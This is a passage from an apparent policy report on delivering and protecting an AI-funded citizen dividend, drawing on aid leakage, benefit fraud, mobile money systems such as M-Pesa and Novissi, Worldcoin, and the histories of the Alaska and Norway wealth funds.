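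The comparison may still understate the effect of publicity, because news also spread by radio and noticeboard, and officials could not be sure which schools had heard it. Reinikka and Svensson estimated that information explained nearly three-quarters of the fall in theft, but Hubbard reports that they later dropped the figure because they had become less comfortable with its assumptions.

Hubbard also compares amounts instead of shares. Between 1995 and 2001 the total grant grew from about 8 billion to 39 billion shillings. The missing amount went from about 6 billion to 7 billion, a fall of only 12% after inflation. Officials kept nearly as much as before, while schools received almost all the growth. This is still a success, since without safeguards the theft would probably have grown with the budget. But a fund whose payments grow quickly could report a falling leakage rate every year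 without stopping any thieves.

The improvement may also have been fragile. Later reports suggested that interest in the published figures had declined, and that parents who no longer paid fees had less reason to check the accounts.

### World Bank aid and offshore accounts

*Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) looked in foreign bank accounts for theft by people who control the national budget, which a school survey cannot detect. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, collects quarterly figures on how much each country's residents hold in banks abroad. The paper compared these figures with the dates of World Bank payments to 22 countries that depended heavily on its aid between 1990 and 2010. It separated 17 havens where the law protected secrecy, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, from 28 other financial centres, such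 as Germany and France.

When a country received aid worth 1% of its yearly output, its residents' deposits in havens grew by about 3.4% more than expected in the same quarter. Their deposits in other centres did not grow. Haven deposits were worth about 2.2% of output in the average country, so

3.4% × 2.2% of output ≈ 0.075% of output

which is about 7.5 cents for each dollar of aid.

The figures do not identify the account owners, so theft is an inference. The result held when the researchers left out quarters with wars, coups, disasters and financial crises, because a war or disaster might bring in aid and frighten the rich into moving their money at the same time. It also held when they used only the aid that could be predicted from earlier commitments. Deposits did not rise before the aid arrived.

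A more serious rival explanation is that local contractors earn money honestly from aid projects and then hide it from the tax office. Andersen and colleagues think this is less likely than theft, because the flow to havens was larger where local firms won a smaller share of the contracts and where the World Bank later judged the projects unsatisfactory. These differences are consistent with theft but were mostly too uncertain to settle the matter. Contractors may also take part in the theft by passing a share of an inflated contract back to officials. Companies paid kickbacks of this kind to Iraq's government under the UN's Oil-for-Food programme.

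The 7.5% is an average for very aid-dependent countries. In the seven that relied most on World Bank aid, the estimate was around 15%. In a wider sample of 46 countries, it was about 4% and could have been zero. The method misses money that thieves spent on property or luxuries, or hid behind a company registered in a third country.

Careful tracking of aid might not reveal this kind of loss, because a government can spend every dollar of aid as agreed and steal its own money that the aid has freed up. A government could do the same if a fund paid AI gains to people through it, or took over a benefit that it had been paying.

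An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that, in badly governed countries, about 15% of oil income ended up in tax havens. Andersen and colleagues suggest that a smaller share of aid is diverted because donors monitor how recipients use it. If a government taxed AI developers itself, the revenue would be more like oil income, because no donor would monitor it.

### Unemployment benefits in the United States

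During the pandemic the United States greatly expanded its unemployment benefits, which the states administer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, checked a sample of payments against other federal databases and scaled up the results. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that fraud probably took between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11% to 15% of the total paid. The Labor Department objected that this was likely an overestimate. GAO stood by its range but added that nobody will ever know the full extent of the fraud with certainty.

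The states themselves had identified only $5.3 billion in fraudulent payments by May 2023 and recovered $1.2 billion. The Labor Department's inspector general, who investigates fraud in its programmes, has since estimated that three federally funded programmes overpaid $118.1 billion in 30 months, according to The Washington Times (2025). The two large estimates cannot be used to confirm each other, because the second includes honest mistakes as well as fraud and covers fewer programmes.

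The weakest programme seems to have been Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, which covered people who could not normally claim unemployment benefits, such as the self-employed. Weidinger (2026), in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, reports that 36% of its payments were improper, based on Labor Department figures. The government counts some errors and missing paperwork as improper payments, as well as fraud, but Weidinger argues that 36% still understates the losses.

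The same inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (DOL OIG, 2026) describes how some of the thefts worked. Three people in Florida helped file at least 357 claims in California, using stolen identities and forged driving licences with photographs of their own group's members. Staff at Michigan's unemployment agency removed fraud warnings from claims, some of them in return for bribes. Investigators also found about $912 million of possibly fraudulent money on prepaid cards or in state offices for unclaimed property, most of it still on unused cards.

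The federal government also sent cash to most households during the pandemic. The first payments reached bank accounts about two weeks after the law passed in March 2020, and the government had made about 160 million by the end of May. Both schemes were emergency measures, but the tax agency sent a set amount to people who were mostly already in its files, whereas state offices had to decide whether applicants had really lost their jobs while millions applied at once. The household payments had problems too, because people too poor to file a tax return often had to register, and some were paid late or not at all.

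In Uganda, the schools lost money that was meant for them. Thieves who defrauded American unemployment programs mostly claimed money on top of what genuine claimants received, so the cost fell on taxpayers and on people whose identities were stolen. Those people may have learned of the theft only when their own claims ran into trouble.

### The fraud against GiveDirectly in Congo

GiveDirectly normally asks people to register their phone cards with an independent mobile money agent. In a remote and violent part of eastern Congo, reaching an agent often meant a long and dangerous journey, so the charity let its own staff register the cards. GiveDirectly's *Fraud in D.R.C* (2023) reports that staff registered cards in recipients' names, kept them, and put different cards in the recipients' phones. When payments began in August 2022, the staff withdrew the money from the cards they had kept,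 with the help of mobile money agents.

The charity's separate teams for enrolment, audits and follow-up calls should have caught this, but the conspirators, some of them senior, had recruited people in each, which let them suppress complaints from families who had received nothing. They also chose the most remote villages, where people were least likely to complain.

In January 2023, newly hired auditors noticed warning signs in another Congolese programme that had not yet started making payments. GiveDirectly stopped both programmes and, with the local prosecutor's help, got phone company records showing where the money had gone. The charity first put the loss at about $900,000 and later at just under $1.2 million. It had recovered $11,500 by November 2023.

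GiveDirectly replaced much of its Congolese staff and now has recipients register their own cards. It set up an outside hotline for whistleblowers, stopped moving staff between the call centre and field teams, and gave community leaders a direct line to senior managers. When it restarted payments in 2024, it began with one village and checked that the money had arrived before paying the others. It also promised to pay the 1,900 families whose first five months of payments had been stolen.

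Late payment did not undo all the harm. The African Mirror published interviews that The New Humanitarian, a news organisation, conducted with 12 victims. Some described debts that people had taken on because they expected the money. Like the villagers in the Kenyan basic income trial, these people had acted on the charity's promise, which made the theft more damaging.

### Comparing the losses

| Programme | Loss | What the figure counts |
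|---|---|---|
| Ugandan school grants, 1991–95 | 87% of the money | Everything that did not reach schools |
| Ugandan school grants, 2001 | About 20% of the money | The same |
| World Bank aid to 22 countries, 1990–2010 | About 7.5% of the money | Only the rise in deposits in havens |
| US unemployment benefits, 2020–23 | 11% to 15% of the money | Estimated fraud, without honest mistakes |
| GiveDirectly, all countries, 2022 | 0.8% of the money | Theft found in Congo, as a share of payments worldwide |
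| GiveDirectly, the Congolese programme | 37% of families | Families whose first five months of payments were stolen |

These figures cannot rank the institutions. The World Bank figure is a minimum for one kind of theft, while the Ugandan one includes money that officials may have spent on something else. The two GiveDirectly figures describe the same fraud. The 0.8% is useful to a donor who wants to know how much of a gift goes missing, but it doesn't show how badly one area did. A global AI fund could also report a tiny average loss while a whole province went unpaid. *GiveDirectly reveals DRC staff stole $900k in mobile cash fraud scheme* (Beasley, 2023) gives a third possible comparison, with the $7 million that the programme planned to pay over two years. The theft was 13% of that total, but the total includes many months of payments that had not yet been made.

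### Where losses are high

Officials could steal most easily when they decided who got the money. The contrast between Zambia's two grants is the clearest evidence, and Ugandan district officials had similar freedom in practice because nobody made them account for the school money. American claims staff had less freedom, but a few took bribes to use what they had.

Money that passes through many hands is also harder to follow. According to The Times Leader's *GAO says fraud risk high in $1.1T of state-run federal programs* (2026), GAO found in July 2026 that 20 federal programmes sending nearly $1.1 trillion through the states were vulnerable to fraud because of how they distribute the money, often through further organisations and contractors. Cutting out intermediaries helps only if someone independent still checks. In Congo, the charity sent money directly to phone cards, but the people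 checking were working with the thieves.

In Uganda, schools that did not know about the grant could not complain about losing it. In Congo, families knew what to expect, but their complaints went to the people who had stolen from them. Recipients therefore need to know the amount they are due and have someone outside the payer's local office to contact if it does not arrive. The phone calls to farmers in Telangana served a similar purpose, since the monitors did not wait for complaints.

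Emergencies make these losses worse. GiveDirectly relaxed its registration rule because of violence, and American states paid unemployment claims faster than they could check them. Speed explains only part of the American problem, because the inspector general says improper payments in unemployment insurance have generally exceeded 10% for two decades. The Andhra Pradesh smartcards left leakage at about 18%, so a rich country's benefit system can lose nearly as large a share as a reformed Indian one.

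If an AI dividend paid everybody the same published amount, officials would have little to decide and people would know exactly what they were owed. The dividend would be easiest to protect if the payer built its recipient lists and complaint lines before the first payment, because a fund that starts during a wave of layoffs will be under pressure to pay first and check later.

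## Mobile money and digital wallets in use

In much of Africa, a fund could pay a dividend through a payment system that people already use every day. GSMA, the trade association of phone operators, counts a service as mobile money only if it is open to people without a bank account and has agents outside bank branches. In *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026*, Storchi (2026) counted 347 such services in 102 countries, with 11 million agents active each month.

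### How the money moves

An agent is usually a shopkeeper who has signed up with the provider. To open an account, a customer shows an identity document and registers a phone number. To pay in $20, she hands the agent cash, and he sends her $20 of electronic money from his own balance, which he bought earlier by paying into the provider's bank account. She can send it on from a basic phone by entering a secret code. The recipient can exchange it for cash by sending it to a nearby agent. The provider charges fees, mainly on transfers and withdrawals, and gives the agent a commission.

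The provider keeps customers' money in ordinary banks. Regulators generally require it to hold enough there to cover every balance and to keep that money separate from its own. To pay 20,000 people $50 each, a fund would transfer $1 million into the provider's account and supply a list of phone numbers. The provider would then credit each number with $50. When people withdrew cash, agents would take electronic money in return and exchange it for money from the bank account.

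Mobile money accounts hold people's money only briefly. In December 2025, $71 billion entered these accounts worldwide and $65 billion left them. A custodian of AI gains would have to hold shares for decades, decide what to buy and vote at company meetings. Phone companies have no particular skill at any of this. Somebody else also has to choose the recipients, though the companies' rules on fees, documents and account limits affect how many of them get paid.

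A Ugandan savings product separates these roles. In April 2025, MTN's mobile money service and the asset manager Sanlam launched Yinvesta, which lets people invest as little as $0.28 by phone. Sanlam's fund puts the money into government bonds, treasury bills and bank deposits, and Uganda's Capital Markets Authority supervises it. A universal basic capital scheme could give people shares through a similar arrangement.

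Mobile money providers also lend to their customers. In 2024, 32% of Kenyan adults borrowed from one. Fuliza, the overdraft service of the Kenyan operator Safaricom, takes repayment from the next money that arrives, so part of a customer's dividend could go to repaying her overdraft before she could spend it.

### Who has an account

Providers had registered 2.3 billion mobile money accounts by 2025, but customers had used only 894 million of them in the past three months and 593 million in the past month. Many people have abandoned accounts or hold several. The World Bank's Global Findex survey, which interviews people instead of counting accounts, found that 15% of the world's adults have a mobile money account, according to FinDev Gateway. That is about 900 million people, so recently used accounts are a much better measure of how many people mobile money reaches than registered accounts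 are.

Coverage also varies widely by region. About 40% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa have mobile money, and half of those have no other kind of account. In other regions, banks or state payment systems often serve the same purpose. In Brazil, Pix, an instant payment system run by the central bank, served 96% of adults in 2024. A global fund would therefore need to combine several payment systems.

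Even a combination would miss many people. About 1.3 billion adults have no account, and nearly 900 million of those own a phone, according to the World Bank (2025). Getting those phone owners to open accounts is mostly a matter of documents, training and persuasion. The remaining 400 million or so have no phone. The World Bank's *The Global Findex 2025* (2025) reports that poorer adults and women are less likely to own a phone, and that income makes more difference than sex.

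Women in low- and middle-income countries were 36% less likely than men to have a mobile money account in 2024, up from 30% in 2021, because men had been signing up faster. The gap varied across the ten countries GSMA surveyed in 2025.

| Share of adults | Women with a phone | Men with a mobile money account | Women with a mobile money account | Women who used it in the past month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
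| Kenya | 93% | 97% | 96% | 92% |
| Ghana | 93% | 94% | 92% | 82% |
| Nigeria | 94% | 61% | 46% | 42% |
| Bangladesh | 71% | 48% | 24% | 14% |
| Ethiopia | 68% | 29% | 13% | 9% |
| Pakistan | 68% | 35% | 13% | 8% |

In Nigeria, the share of women with an account rose by 21 percentage points in one year, so low coverage need not last. Lack of a phone is still a barrier in some places. GSMA's *Progress in closing the mobile money gender gap has stalled* reports that 400 million women, many of them rural and poor, have no phone.

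GSMA also asked people who had heard of mobile money but had no account what stopped them. In Pakistan, 39% of the women and 14% of the men said their family did not approve. In Ethiopia, 60% of the women did not know how to use the service, and 34% of the men blamed an unreliable network. In India, about a fifth lacked the necessary documents. Older people probably face several of these obstacles at once, since they are less likely to read well or to have grown up with phones. The question left out people who had not heard of mobile money, including many of those hardest to reach.

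A dividend for everybody would also strain mobile money agents. Each active agent serves about 54 active accounts. If all 54 customers tried to withdraw $50 each on the day the dividend arrived, the agent would need $2,700 in cash, which few village shops keep. Paying people on different days of the month would ease the problem.

### M-Pesa and poverty in Kenya

The best-known evidence that mobile money itself reduces poverty is a 2016 study of Kenya's M-Pesa service by the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack, published in the journal *Science*. They estimated that M-Pesa had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of poverty and led 185,000 women to move into business or retail as their main occupation. Households headed by women gained the most.

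Suri and Jack surveyed the same households several times from 2008 onwards. They compared living conditions in 2014 between households that gained many M-Pesa agents nearby in the early years and those that gained few. They thought the difference arose because people with access saved more and could get help quickly from distant relatives. In an earlier paper, they found that a bad harvest or an illness cut spending by about 7% in households without M-Pesa and hardly at all in households that used it.

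The agents were not placed at random, so the estimate is reliable only if they did not spread first to places that were about to prosper anyway. That assumption is harder to check than the results of the Kenyan cash trials.

In a 2019 critique in the *Review of African Political Economy*, Milford Bateman, Maren Duvendack and Nicholas Loubere argued that Suri and Jack had counted new small businesses without counting the ones that failed or the existing traders who lost customers to the new businesses. They also said the study neglected the debts people ran up through their phones and the profits that went to Safaricom's shareholders, many of them abroad.

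The point about business failures weakens the claim that M-Pesa helped women into better work, because a move into petty trade may not last. It weakens the finding about emergencies less, because that finding does not depend on anyone starting a business. The emergency finding matters more for a dividend, because people who receive money by phone can cheaply send some of it to relatives, including those the fund has missed.

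### Togo's Novissi programme

In April 2020, as the pandemic closed markets, Togo's government launched a cash programme called Novissi. People applied by dialling a short code on any phone, and the system checked them against the voter register, which listed each voter's home area and occupation. Accepted applicants received money in their mobile accounts almost at once. The first payments went mainly to informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé.

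Later that year GiveDirectly paid for an extension to poor rural areas. The occupations in the voter register were little use there because most people were farmers, and Togo had no register of household incomes. Researchers working with the government first used satellite images and survey data to map poverty and pick the 100 poorest cantons (small local districts). Then they interviewed several thousand people by phone about their living standards and compared the answers with their phone records, such as how often they called and how far they travelled. They trained an algorithm to recognise which patterns of phone use went with poverty and used it to estimate the poverty of every other subscriber. The programme paid the people the algorithm ranked as poorest.

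Emily Aiken, Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues, who worked on the system, published a test of it in *Nature* in 2022. They measured how often each method wrongly left out poor people. The phone method made 4% to 21% fewer of these errors than paying everyone in the poorest areas, the option Togo had been considering. They estimated that it made 9% to 35% more than a full household register would have.

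These are relative changes, so the absolute changes are smaller. If targeting by area missed 50 of every 100 poor people, the phone method would miss between 40 and 48. It was better than the other options available in an emergency, but it still missed a large share of poor people. It also could not identify anyone without a phone, and people needed a voter card and had to hear about the programme in time to apply.

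Phone records were less useful for measuring the effects of the payments. In a randomised trial of the rural payments, surveys showed that recipients had more to eat, had better mental health and rated their economic position higher. Estimates of their wellbeing from phone data missed these gains. A fund that monitored its dividend only through phone records might wrongly conclude that the dividend had no effect.

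Togo's government, which one family has led since 1967, registered applicants and sent the payments, while GiveDirectly supplied money and outside researchers supplied the method. This let the charity reach rural people within months, through a state that many donors would hesitate to fund directly. But it also led the government to analyse records of its citizens' calls and movements, which police could use for other purposes. According to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion* (2026), the minister responsible, Cina Lawson, said in February 2026 that the work had led to a permanent team of 25 data scientists, who now help other ministries. A dividend for everybody could use Novissi's registration and payment methods without collecting call records.

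### Who can interrupt the payments

Several governments have used their power over phone networks and wallet companies to stop payments. During Uganda's election in February 2016, the communications regulator ordered operators to switch off mobile money along with social media. After war broke out in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2020, the authorities cut phone and banking services there and froze accounts opened in the region. Most services returned only after the peace agreement two years later. In Myanmar, the military, which took power in 2021, has ordered wallet companies to freeze the accounts of people it links to the resistance.

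Sudan's war shows how much people can come to depend on a digital wallet when banks close. Fighting shut most bank branches in Khartoum in April 2023, and many people turned to Bankak, the Bank of Khartoum's phone app, which falls outside GSMA's definition of mobile money because it is a banking app. Volunteers used it to receive donations for community kitchens. In February 2024 the country's networks went down almost completely, and operators and officials blamed the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army. Kitchens had to close because they could not receive money, and some people paid for time on satellite internet terminals to reach their accounts. In April 2025 the phone company Zain launched another wallet, Bede, in Sudan. A second wallet helps if the first company fails, but not if both rely on the same broken network, so a fund paying people in a war would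 also want some way to hand out cash.

Taxes also disrupt payments, though less visibly. Ghana began charging 1.5% on electronic transfers in May 2022, cut the rate to 1% in January 2023 and abolished the tax in April 2025. People responded to the tax by using mobile money less and splitting up their transfers. Storchi uses this and similar cases to argue that governments should not tax such transactions at all. GSMA's members would profit from that policy, and the Ghanaian evidence is mixed. The tax raised much less than the government first hoped but more than its revised targets, and the total value of transfers kept rising, partly because of high inflation.

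In 2025 Mali introduced a 1% tax on mobile money withdrawals and Cameroon a 0.2% tax on transactions. A 1% tax on a small dividend is only a few cents, but it adds to the provider's fee. Sending money between countries costs far more. In early 2025, sending $200 by mobile money cost an average of 3.63% worldwide, and in sub-Saharan Africa the cost was 8.78%. A global fund that paid people by phone would do better to send one large sum to each country and distribute it there.

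A dominant operator can also set hard terms. M-Pesa has about nine-tenths of Kenya's mobile money customers, so a foundation that wanted to replace it would first have to persuade millions of people to open accounts with a smaller rival. Regulators can make this easier. In 2014, Kenya's competition authority told Safaricom, which runs M-Pesa, to let its agents work for other companies too. In Tanzania, where agents are not tied to one provider and companies other than banks can issue electronic money, the number of agents grew from 2,757 in 2008 to 280,675 in 2016. Price controls are less reliable because in some countries limits on fees have cut agents' earnings and discouraged them from opening in rural areas.

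### World and its iris scans

World, which began as Worldcoin in 2023, is a private attempt to list every person once, as a global dividend would require. OpenAI head Sam Altman co-founded it. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and creates a digital credential, World ID, which shows that its owner is a real person who has not registered before. People who register can receive small monthly grants of the project's cryptocurrency, WLD, for about a year. Blockworks' *World's killer consumer app might be UBI* compares these grants to a basic income, and the founders promoted the system as a foundation for one.

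By May 2026, Tools for Humanity, the company that develops World, had counted 18,038,855 verified people, under 2% of World's target of a billion. It had also counted 932,131,422 tokens distributed, or about 52 per verified person if no one else received any. In March 2026 the World Foundation, which governs the network, sold tokens to private buyers at an average of $0.2719, according to The Defiant's *World Foundation Completes $65 Million Worldcoin Token Sale* (2026). At that price, the average payout since the launch was worth about $14.

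The same tokens would have been worth over $450 at their peak two years earlier, based on the price fall of more than 97% reported in BeInCrypto's *Sam Altman’s World Foundation Sells $65 Million in Worldcoin* (2026). Early recipients who sold in time did well, but nobody could have planned a household budget around the grants. The payouts also have no connection with AI gains. The project creates the tokens itself, and they are worth only what buyers will pay. WLD gives its owners no share in the profits of OpenAI or any other AI developer.

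Regulators objected mainly to the scans. Kenya suspended the project in August 2023, days after its launch. Spain and Hong Kong banned it, and Germany and Argentina opened investigations, according to Fortune (2025). The company said it did not store personal or biometric data and the information stayed on users' phones. South Korea fined the project about $830,000, and Brazil ordered it to stop paying people for scans, AI CERTs reports. Brazil's regulator reasoned that payment could undermine free consent to give up biometric data. A dividend that required an iris scan would meet the same objection, because the poorest people are the least able to refuse the money.

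The World Foundation and Tools for Humanity are separate organisations, but they depend heavily on each other. Tools for Humanity makes the Orbs and writes the software. The foundation paid it 93.7 million WLD for work completed in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *World Foundation Remains Focused on Building WLD-Native Economy Across World Protocol*. That is about a tenth of the number of tokens distributed by May 2026. The project has raised about $492.5 million from investors and token buyers, and the foundation plans to support the network with fees from the applications that use it, according to The Block's *World Foundation raises $52.5 million in WLD token sale with one-year lockup*.

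In June 2026 Tools for Humanity laid off staff and published a new strategy to concentrate on the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and South Korea, cut back in most other countries and charge businesses for checking that users are human. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* notes that the strategy did not mention a basic income. On October 18 World launched a version of its identity service for banks. *World launches World ID suite for banks* (Abrams, 2026) reports that World named Bain Capital, one of its investors, as a design partner but did not name any bank using the product.

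Ricardo Macieira, the company's European manager, said in 2023 that it did not expect to fund a basic income itself but would be happy to provide the infrastructure for governments or others to do so (Fortune, 2023). That role was modest and sensible, but World is now moving towards customers who can pay for identity checks. Most of the people who would be hardest to identify for a global dividend live elsewhere. Kenya's 2023 suspension would have stopped a fund that relied on World from adding anyone there to its list.

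## Public wealth funds and citizen dividends over decades

A few years can be enough to show that a payment system works, but a fund that holds AI gains has to be preserved for decades by governments that did not create it and may badly need the money. Among funds that pay citizens directly, Alaska's has been under this pressure the longest.

### Alaska's protected fund

In 1976, with large oil revenues on the way, Alaskans voted to amend the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund. The fund receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income. The state may invest this principal but cannot spend it without another constitutional amendment.

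The fund's investment income has no such protection. In 1980 the legislature decided to use some of it for a yearly dividend, with larger payments for people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court struck down that plan because it treated residents unequally, and the state began paying everyone the same amount, $1,000, in 1982. Governor Jay Hammond, who championed the dividend, expected recipients to stop politicians from raiding the fund.

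The dividend has a formula, which is still in state law:

dividend = (21% × the fund's income over the past five years × ½) ÷ number of eligible residents

If the fund earned $20 billion in five years and 600,000 people qualified, each would receive $3,500. One year without income would lower the payment by only about a fifth.

For more than three decades, Alaska's legislature approved roughly the dividends the formula produced. By 2016 oil prices had collapsed and the state had a multibillion-dollar deficit. Lawmakers approved an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it, and each eligible Alaskan received $1,022. According to the Juneau Empire's *Walker limits PFD checks to $1,000*, Walker said the fund would otherwise have run out in four years. The constitution barred the state from spending the principal, so only the account holding unspent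 income could have run out.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, arguing that the legislature could permanently commit the fund's income to dividends, beyond the reach of a veto. They relied on the 1976 amendment, which sends that income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The constitution generally forbids the state to reserve revenue for a purpose in advance, because its framers wanted each legislature and governor to control spending. The court held that the amendment exempted money going into the fund from this rule, but not the income coming out. Dividends therefore need a new appropriation every year, which the governor can veto. *Alaska's Biggest Fiscal Hurdle* (Hall, 2026), a state representative's presentation, notes that the 73-word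 constitutional clause does not contain the word "dividend".

### Alaska's shrinking dividend

In 2018 Alaska's legislature began drawing a set percentage of the Permanent Fund's value each year for public services as well as dividends. The fund now pays for 50% to 60% of state operations, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), so larger dividends leave less money for schools and health care.

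In October 2026 Alaska began paying nearly 600,000 people $1,200 each. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) divides this into a $1,000 dividend and $200 of energy relief. The old statutory formula would have paid about $3,650 according to the governor's budget, as Sabbatini reports in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget*, or roughly $3,900 according to Keithley's *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (2026). Recipients therefore got about a third of the formula amount. Prices have more than tripled since the first dividend in 1982, so the payment also buys only about a third of what that one did.

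The voting rules favour a small dividend. A simple majority can pass a balanced budget, but a budget that draws on the state's reserve needs a three-quarters vote in each chamber. A $1,000 dividend costs about $674 million, while the full dividend under the formula would have cost $2.4 billion and left a large deficit. Voters still have some influence, because lawmakers since 2020 have approved bigger dividends in election years than in other years.

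Keithley, who campaigns for full dividends, calls the cut a tax. He uses a University of Alaska study to argue that every $1 billion raised this way costs Alaskan households about $860 million, compared with as little as $680 million for a seasonal sales tax, which tourists would help to pay. The cut also takes the same amount from a poor person as from a rich one. A family of four lost nearly $10,000 in 2026, based on the governor's estimate of what the formula would have paid. The argument for the cut is that Alaska has no personal income tax or statewide sales tax, so a legislature that honoured the formula would have to find $1.7 billion elsewhere.

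The fund has done much better than the dividend. APFC (2026), the state corporation that manages it, reports that the fund was worth $91.9 billion at the end of June.

| Part of the Permanent Fund, June 2026 | Amount | Who can spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | $59.4 billion | Nobody, without a constitutional amendment |
| Gains on the principal's investments, not yet sold | $14.4 billion | Nobody until the fund sells, then the legislature |
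| Income committed to the 2026–27 budget | $4.0 billion | The state, for services and dividends |
| Other income, including gains not yet sold | $14.1 billion | The legislature, once the fund sells |

Even the principal is not fully protected. It needs a yearly transfer from the spendable income to keep up with inflation, and only the legislature can order one. Lawmakers ordered none in seven of the past twelve years, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). In the latest year, the fund earned $8.2 billion and lawmakers skipped a transfer of about $1.5 billion. That money stayed in the fund, but in the part that a future legislature can spend.

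The arrangement is still disputed in Alaska. Stone (2026) reports in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program* that Walker, running for governor again, proposed ending the dividend with one payment of $10,000, a little over eight years' worth at the 2026 rate. APFC wants to merge the two accounts, constitutionally protect 95% of the fund, and let the legislature decide how to divide the yearly draw. Governor-elect Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins also plans a constitutional amendment. In *The fiscal amendment* (2026), Keithley objects that a single protected account would secure the government's revenue but not families' dividends, unless the amendment covers both.

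Alaska has paid a dividend in 45 consecutive years. After its first payment, a scheme with a 5% chance of ending each year would have had about a 10% chance of lasting that long, and one with a 1% chance of ending would have had about a 64% chance. The record is therefore good evidence of durability, although people study Alaska partly because its dividend survived. But the calculation considers only whether payments continue, not how large they are, and Alaska's dividend lost two-thirds of its promised value without missing a year.

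### Norway's spending rule

Norway's fund, also built on oil, pays no dividend. The government uses it to cover the gap between its spending and its ordinary revenue. According to the IMF, the guideline is to withdraw about 3% of the fund's value a year, its expected long-run return after inflation, with room for more in a recession. Norway set the rate at 4% in 2001 and lowered it to 3% in 2017. The Norwegian government's *Fiscal policy in 2026* puts withdrawals in the 2026 budget at 579 billion kroner, equal to 2.8% of the fund and 26.8% of public spending.

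Norway's spending rule is a political agreement that a parliamentary majority could drop at any time, yet it has lasted a quarter of a century. Alaska's dividend formula was written into law, but the state followed it for less than 35 years before a single veto ended the practice. Strong legal wording may matter less than how badly a government needs the money. Norwegians pay high taxes, so their fund covers about a quarter of the government budget, while Alaska's covers more than half of state operations. Norway's need is growing, though. The OECD economist Blöchliger describes a debate about adding another spending rule, because withdrawals finance a growing share of public spending, which makes the budget more vulnerable to a sudden fall in the fund's value.

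Norway also divides the work among the finance ministry, which sets the investment strategy, parliament, which endorses the most important choices, and the central bank, Norges Bank, which invests the money. The Norwegian government's *Executive summary* of its 2026 report on the fund attributes about 97% of the fund's value to the money paid in and the return on the ministry's benchmark, a standard list of investments that the bank largely follows. Politicians therefore make the choices that matter most financially in public, and a corrupt or incompetent fund manager could do only limited damage before the returns visibly diverged from the benchmark.

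Recent disputes have been over which companies the fund may own. In 2025 it faced an outcry over its stakes in Israeli companies connected to the war in Gaza. It sold those stakes and one in the American manufacturer Caterpillar, which angered some Republicans in Congress. In November 2025 Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg won a majority in parliament to pause the fund's ethics council, which recommends companies to exclude (Gjerde and Andreassen 2026, *Mener Etikkrådet har blitt tannløst*). ICAN Norway, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, objects in *Hva skjer med Oljefondets investeringer?* that the pause skipped the usual committee stage and that the interim rules prevent the fund from excluding any company on ethical grounds.

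On October 15, 2026, a government-appointed committee proposed letting the fund invest in some companies that make nuclear weapons and, according to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), giving the central bank more responsibility for following up companies in the portfolio. Stoltenberg called it a paradox that a NATO member's fund cannot invest in the companies that make NATO's deterrent. The Greens, the Socialist Left and some of his Labour colleagues attacked the proposal, according to Norway's News in English in *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026), and the government has yet to decide. The Norwegian government's *The Government Pension Fund 2026* (2026) warns that foreigners may see the fund as a tool of Norwegian foreign policy and react accordingly.

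None of this has affected the money Norway withdraws. The spending rule has outlasted many governments, but parliament suspended the ethics council within weeks, so a fund can keep excellent accounts and still suddenly change how it uses its power as an owner. That power would matter a great deal to an AI developer whose shares a fund held.

### Iran and Mongolia

Iran came closer than any other large country to paying everyone. In December 2010 the government sharply raised the prices of petrol, electricity, bread and other subsidised goods. In return it paid 455,000 rials a month, about $45 at the time, for each person. It had already opened bank accounts for heads of households and deposited the first payments, so people could see the money before prices went up. More than 70 million people, over 90% of the population, received it.

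Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei estimated in 2018 that Iran's payment was at first worth more than a quarter of median income per person, and found little sign that it made people work less. The programme's main success was reaching people, which many others fail to do.

The amount, however, stayed at 455,000 rials while prices roughly quadrupled over the next eight years, so the payment kept only about a quarter of its purchasing power. International sanctions and the falling rial caused much of the inflation. The programme contributed too, because the extra revenue from higher prices did not cover the payments and the government borrowed from the central bank to fill the gap. Inflation reduced the payment's value without parliament having to vote for a cut, which was much easier than taking people off the list. When the government asked better-off Iranians to give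 up the money voluntarily in 2014, only about 2.4 million did so. In 2022 the government introduced larger payments for most households, and inflation has been eroding those too.

Mongolia's payments failed sooner. Before the 2008 election, one main party promised each citizen 1 million tögrög (about $860) from the country's new mines, and the other promised 1.5 million. They formed a coalition, created a Human Development Fund and from 2010 paid every citizen cash, mostly 21,000 tögrög (about $17) a month. The mines were not yet earning enough to fund this, so the government used advance payments from mining companies and loans against future income, and the fund never built up any capital. In 2012 the government stopped the monthly payments to adults and went back to paying only for children.

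Both programmes were popular and paid nearly everyone. Their popularity kept Iran's payment nominally in place and pushed Mongolia's politicians to promise more than they could fund. A party that won an election by promising an AI dividend before AI gains had reached the treasury could easily repeat Mongolia's mistake by borrowing against shares or taxes that it expected to be worth more later.

### The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians

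The Eastern Band's payments, which Yelizarova contrasts with Alaska's, come from a casino that opened in North Carolina in 1997. The tribe gives half of the profits to its members, now about 16,000 people, and spends the other half on tribal services. U.S. law requires a tribe that shares casino profits with its members to have a distribution plan approved by the federal government, which makes the split harder to change than a line in a yearly budget. The tribe's government is also guaranteed its own half, so it has less reason to take from the members' half.

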